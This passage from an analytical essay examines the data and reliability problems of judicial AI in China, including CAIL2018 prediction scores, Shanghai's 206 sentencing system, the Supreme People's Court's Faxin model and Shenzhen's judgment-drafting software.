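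Song also attributes the gap to copyright. The main free library of British judgments restricted computer use of its texts, while Chinese copyright law does not protect court documents, so the comparison doesn't show how much the format alone helps. Wang Xinqing complains that judgments are too alike, but the same uniformity helps the annotators. A program can use a standard heading to find where the reasoning should be, even if the judge wrote only two sentences under it.

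### What language models change

Current language models remove much of the difficulty with wording. They can recognise that a sentence about relatives bringing in the defendant may describe voluntary surrender, even if no programmer listed that phrase. They can also read scans and use context to correct a misread word. Context helps less with a misread number, because 3,000 yuan and 8,000 yuan may both make sense.

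If a judgment does not mention compensation, the defendant may have paid nothing, or the judge may have left the payment out. A developer can tell the model to record "not stated" instead of "no", which avoids a false entry but does not supply the missing fact.

A model also cannot recover the judge's real reasons by writing convincing ones. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Charge Predictions for Criminal Cases*, proposed generating the court's reasoning from the facts of a case, to make predicted charges easier to interpret. Such software learns from the reasons judges published. Given the facts of the fight between neighbours, it could produce a sound paragraph about the injury and the confession, but it would leave out the family's threat, which was also missing from the judgment.

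Language models may even make future judgments less informative. In the Shenzhen court that Liu and Li studied, a model drafts the reasons after the judge has decided. If more courts work this way, judgments could become longer and better argued, as the 2018 guidance intended, but contain less evidence of how the judge reached the decision. Later models trained on those judgments would then be learning partly from text written by earlier models.

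### Opening more of the file

Zuo's remedy in 2018 was to look beyond judgments. He wanted police, prosecutors, justice departments and courts to release all records that meet the conditions for publication, and to connect their databases. He named indictments, notes of pre-trial meetings, hearing transcripts and case-file materials as sources that researchers had hardly used. Speech recognition and text extraction could turn what he called "zombie data" into usable figures, and the spread of electronic case files made this more practical.

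These sources would fill some of the gaps in the invented case. The investigation file should contain the witness's withdrawn statement, and the transcript would show whether the defence argued that the neighbour struck first. Neither would necessarily mention the family's threat. If anyone took notes of the judges' discussion, they might mention it, but they are unlikely to meet the conditions for publication.

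Courts could train software on their own case files without publishing them, but access to the files is not enough. According to Zuo, Shanghai's system for criminal cases mainly checked whether evidence met formal legal requirements and had more trouble assessing its substance.

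## How reliable are sentencing and case-prediction tools built on these data?

Judges told Zuo that their city's similar-case system did not find similar cases. They said its results came from only a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and only some years. Many judges turned to private companies' search sites on the open internet.

These complaints are detailed enough to be credible, but Zuo does not say how many judges made them or how many searches failed. The evidence from Jiangsu province is weaker, because the judges who did not use their system may have found that it worked badly or may never have been shown how to use it. For Shanghai's "206" system, Zuo relies on another scholar's 2017 remark, made when the system was new, that it mainly checked the form of evidence.

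The judges' switch to private sites also complicates the argument about data, because those sites probably relied largely on the same published judgments. If their searches worked better, the official system's faults lay at least partly in its software or in the judgments its builders chose to load.

### What a prediction score measures

Researchers can score a prediction tool because it gives an answer, whereas judges using a similar-case system decide for themselves what the earlier cases imply. To score a tool, researchers hold back some past cases from training, give the model the facts of each, and count how often its answer matches the court's.

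The best-known Chinese test of this kind is CAIL2018, a public dataset of more than 2.6 million criminal cases from China Judgments Online. A model uses the court's account of the facts to predict which of 183 criminal law articles the court applied, which of 202 charges it convicted on, and how long the sentence was. Early models predicted charges much more accurately than prison terms.

Charges are easier to predict partly because the court wrote its account of the facts after deciding the case. Chinese law treats secretly taking a phone as theft and openly grabbing it as a separate crime, snatching. Once the court writes that the defendant "secretly took" the phone, the charge is nearly settled. Before the trial, the victim might say that the defendant grabbed it, while the defendant might claim to have borrowed it. A high score on finished judgments doesn't show that a model can deal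 with that dispute.

The score also measures agreement with the judge's decision, which may be wrong. Suppose judges choose between prison and a suspended sentence in 100 cases and get 85 of them right. A model that agrees with the judges in 90 of the cases scores 90%. But it could be right in as few as 75 cases, if all ten disagreements are in cases the judges got right, or as many as 95, if all ten are in cases they got wrong.

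Some sentences are easy to predict because they vary little. The basic penalty for drunk driving in China is one to six months' detention. A program that ignores the facts of each case and always predicts three and a half months will never be off by more than two and a half months within that range. A sentencing model should at least beat that program, and its average error in months is hard to interpret without such a comparison.

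### Two American comparisons

In one of the American studies that Zuo cites, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used more than 150,000 felony cases to examine decisions about releasing defendants. Their model predicted what defendants would do if released, so the researchers could compare it with the judges instead of treating the judges' decisions as the standard. By Zuo's account, following the model could have cut the number of people in custody by 25% without increasing crime, or cut crime by 20% with the same number in custody.

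That study has a gap too, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But sentencing has no comparable outcome to test against, because nothing that happens after a trial can prove that 14 months was the right punishment and 10 months was wrong.

Some Chinese software is closer to the American bail model. According to Guo and Yang, prosecutors in Yuncheng, in Shanxi province, use 60 variables to score the danger suspects pose and sort them into five risk levels before deciding whether to detain them. Prosecutors could test those scores against the later conduct of the suspects they released. A good result would be little evidence that sentencing software is reliable, though, because predicting a suspect's conduct is a different task from sentencing.

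Zuo's other main example, the US Supreme Court model built by Daniel Katz and colleagues, does predict judges' decisions. Using only information available before each decision, it matched about 70% of the court's decisions and 71.9% of the justices' individual votes. That 70% may be a greater achievement than 95% on facts that a judge wrote up after the decision.

### Shanghai's 206 system

The 206 system has changed a good deal since the remark Zuo quotes. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, describes it as in its fourth version. Shanghai's high court built it with the technology company iFlytek, and more than 400 officials from the courts, prosecution and police advised about 300 of the company's staff. The system now suggests sentences as well as checking evidence.

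Ma Changshan, a law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, gives some of the early figures for training data in 司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度 ("The Reshaping Effect of Judicial AI and Its Limits", 2020). Developers based the guide to evidence in homicide cases on 591 cases that Shanghai closed between 2012 and 2016. They trained the sentencing model for theft on 300,000 cases from across the country. For a related system covering civil and administrative cases, staff labelled about 5,800 electronic case files on eight kinds of dispute. One of those kinds was traffic-accident disputes, and Shanghai's courts received 51,312 of them in 2016 alone. The labelled files for all eight kinds equalled about 11% of that number.

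These figures show that court developers have worked with internal files, which outside researchers rarely see. Ma also uses them to argue against the idea of a "full sample", on which Zuo relies. Someone has to choose the years and places that the sample covers, and a different choice could produce quite different data. A complete record of theft cases from 2012 to 2016 would still be a poor guide to later sentences if the sentencing rules changed in 2017.

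*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) provides better evidence of how the system performs, based on data from Shanghai's prosecutors. The software uses more than 50 variables, including a suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. Cases handled with its help took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

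The difference of about ten percentage points suggests that the software helps prosecutors anticipate what judges will accept. It doesn't show that the sentences were fairer. If prosecutors used the software more often in routine cases, judges would probably have accepted more of those recommendations anyway. Judges can also consult 206 themselves, so a prosecutor and a judge may agree because they have seen the same number.

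Wu and Lin found that prosecutors had great difficulty departing from the suggested sentence once they had seen it, even when the facts called for a different one. Some prosecutors also show defendants the suggested sentence while negotiating a guilty plea. Defence lawyers have the most reason to look for mistakes in the software's output, but they can't check it because they have no access to the system, and they often don't know that anyone is using it.

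*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) helps explain why Chinese courts might still call such a system reliable. Courts in the United States, Britain and Australia mostly understand reliability as accuracy in the individual case, which the parties test by arguing against each other. Chinese courts give priority to the reliability of the whole system, which central authorities supervise. Software that makes sentences more uniform can therefore meet the Chinese standard while making serious mistakes about individual defendants.

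### Warnings, and the rule that judges decide

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of AI in Judicial Fields*, issued in December 2022, set limits on such software. However advanced the technology becomes, AI may not replace a judge's decision. Its results are only for reference, responsibility stays with the judge, and users may refuse its help or stop using it at any time. Courts must also explain a tool's functions, performance and limits in terms users can understand.

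The same document supports software that warns of unusual judgments. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, Jiangsu's version compares the judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. Ma describes a stronger form in Shanghai. Judges were free to disagree with the software, but if they kept a sentence that 206 had flagged, the system sent the judgment to the head of their division for discussion.

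Warnings can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model agrees with judges in 80 of 100 cases, and warnings persuade the judges to change their decisions in half of the other 20. Agreement rises to 90%, although the model has not improved. To measure accuracy properly, a court would have to record each judge's view before showing the prediction. Wu and Lin recommend that judges form an initial opinion first, though their reason is to protect judges' independence.

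### Language models in the courts

The Supreme People's Court introduced its own large language model, Faxin, in November 2024. Sprick (2026), in *AI for China's Courts*, calls it the court's first proprietary large language model, though other developers had already built language models for Chinese courts. The People's Court Press developed it, according to Xinhua's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024). The Shanghai news site Kankanews describes it as a base on which others can build legal tools, and says it comes with data, computing power and testing resources.

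The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a national platform, probably the same system, with 320 million items, including rulings, cases and legal opinions. That is about twice the number of documents on China Judgments Online, so the platform must contain a lot of other material, but we can't tell from the total how much of it is unpublished judgments. A separate search tool used in Inner Mongolia covers 120 million judgments and the same number of items of legal scholarship, so a collection can be large without containing many more decisions than the public can see.

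If the Faxin model was trained on all the courts' judgments, including those that only court staff can read, that would resolve much of Zuo's complaint about missing cases. His complaint about missing reasons might still apply, because the published description of the platform does not mention judges' internal reports or notes of their discussions.

Shenzhen's court has built its own trial-assistance system on the Supreme People's Court's model. It analyses the facts and the points in dispute, finds precedents and drafts reasons. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that in the July to September after the system was introduced, the city's courts resolved 31% more civil and commercial cases than before. Judges in those fields resolved an average of 49 cases a month, up 48.5% from 33 a year earlier. The increase per judge could be larger than the total increase because fewer judges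 were handling these cases, or because the court calculated the two figures differently.

Zheng (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that each Shenzhen judge handled 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, and that courts in dozens more cities would adopt the system. The high court of Hainan province says its drafting software lets judges produce judgments in less than half the time.

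All these figures measure speed. A judge who finishes 50% more cases may be doing less routine typing, or may be reading drafts less carefully. To tell the difference, the court could publish how often higher courts overturned its decisions before and after it adopted the system, and how often judges corrected a wrong fact or citation in a draft. Reversal rates would miss some errors because not every losing party appeals.

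Shenzhen's system also needs a different test from a prediction model. In the procedure that Liu and Li describe, the judge decides before the model drafts the reasons, so there is no prediction to score. The main risk is that the model will write a persuasive defence of a bad decision. Researchers could give it the same case file twice with opposite outcomes and ask experienced judges to assess the reasons without knowing the real result. If both sets of reasons were equally convincing, drafting them with the model would be a poor check on whether the judge had decided correctly.

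The official position is still that AI is an auxiliary tool, even though the software has improved. Shenzhen's court kept to this position in its later guidelines on AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. It issued the guidelines with the research institute SRIBD and Tsinghua University.

### Would better data be enough?

Ma doubts that complete records would solve the problem. In routine cases he expects software to make decisions more consistent, because a model that learns from thousands of judges can average out their moods and preferences. His doubts are about hard cases, where people disagree about what justice requires. For example, one man forged a hospital's payment stamps to get dialysis for his wife, cheating it of more than 170,000 yuan, and the court gave him a suspended sentence. Everyone knew the facts, but it was hard to decide how much weight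 to give his motive.

This is a good argument against letting a model decide such cases alone, but a weaker one against letting it advise, since judges also disagree about how much weight a motive deserves. Ma replies that one judge's error stays local and others can correct it, while a software error recurs in every court that uses the software. Averaging across judges does not fully solve this, because it removes mistakes that differ from judge to judge but preserves any prejudice that most of them share.

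Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, worries more about how these tools affect argument in court. In 人工智能时代的法律议论 ("Legal Argument in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", 2019), Ji accepts Zuo's point that China's judicial data are poor and adds that they are inconsistent in format. But he thinks even good software could reduce a hearing to a formality if it set the relevant questions in advance. He also argues that computers cannot make value judgments or decide which of two valid rules should come first.

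The technical part of this argument is out of date. Ji wrote that legal dialogue systems lacked common sense and reasoned poorly, which is no longer true of the best language models. These models can argue for either of two conflicting rules, but choosing between the rules is still the court's job, and the losing party may want a person to hear the argument and answer for the choice.

Ji did suggest a way to compute with values. It treats legal arguments as points in a network and links any two that bear on each other. In his example of six arguments, the third has four links, more than any other, so a simple count ranks it first. A second method gives each argument the sum of its neighbours' scores and repeats the calculation until the relative scores settle. The third argument then falls behind two others that have only three links each, because two of its neighbours connect to nothing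 else. Both methods are consistent, but they rank different arguments first, so someone has to choose which to use. An argument's links to other arguments are also a doubtful measure of how much it should count in a particular case.

The sociologist Qiu Zeqi and colleagues make a more recent proposal in *Datafication of Expert Knowledge and AI for Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). They think the shortage is one of expert knowledge in a form that machines can use. Experts would first identify knowledge that software can't already extract, including unwritten knowledge such as how to tell whether a chain of evidence is complete. Legal and technical specialists would then agree on a structure for this knowledge and turn it into data.

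Qiu and colleagues tried this on China's Personal Information Protection Law. They broke its rules into conditions and consequences, and into who may or must do what. A dictionary written by experts grouped different phrases for the same legal concept, and rules for eight common sentence patterns captured the links between concepts. Where the law referred vaguely to "laws and administrative regulations", annotators marked the reference so that an expert could supply the right ones.

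The method could help with the text-reading problems that Zuo describes, and it does not require millions of cases. But a statute is easier to work with than a judgment because it contains no disputed facts or hidden reasons. Experts may also describe how judges should decide cases, whereas a prediction model has to learn how they actually do. Zuo had already complained that Chinese developers built models from rules and neglected practice. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion will lose some knowledge and that the data will reflect the experts' biases.

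### Zuo's case for specialised tools

Zuo's answer to the general-purpose products on the Chinese market was to build tools specifically for law. Several of the foreign successes he cites were even narrower. One British law firm used software in certain property disputes to extract and check details from official title documents. The documents had a regular format, and a lawyer could compare the extracted details with the original.

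Zuo also says that such tools can be built on "small data" if careful empirical research has made the data accurate and representative. This is more practical than requiring a full sample. A tool for one offence needs good records of that offence, and its developers can ask judges which facts matter and check whether the files contain them.

Drunk driving is probably the offence best suited to a sentencing tool. Zuo considers its published record fairly complete, and its main facts, such as blood alcohol level and the damage caused, are easy to record. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes software in which a judge selects these factors and sees the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge can understand that average and ignore it if the case is unusual. Corruption is much less suitable, because fewer judgments are public and the considerations Zuo suspects judges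 of leaving out are more likely to matter.

By this standard, the Faxin model is only partly specialised. It is built for law, but it is meant for almost every kind of legal work, from advising the public to helping judges. A judge could not tell from a good average score across all those tasks whether to trust the model on a particular charge, so its developers would need to publish separate results for each use. They already have a reason to do so, because the 2022 opinion requires courts to explain a tool's performance and limits.
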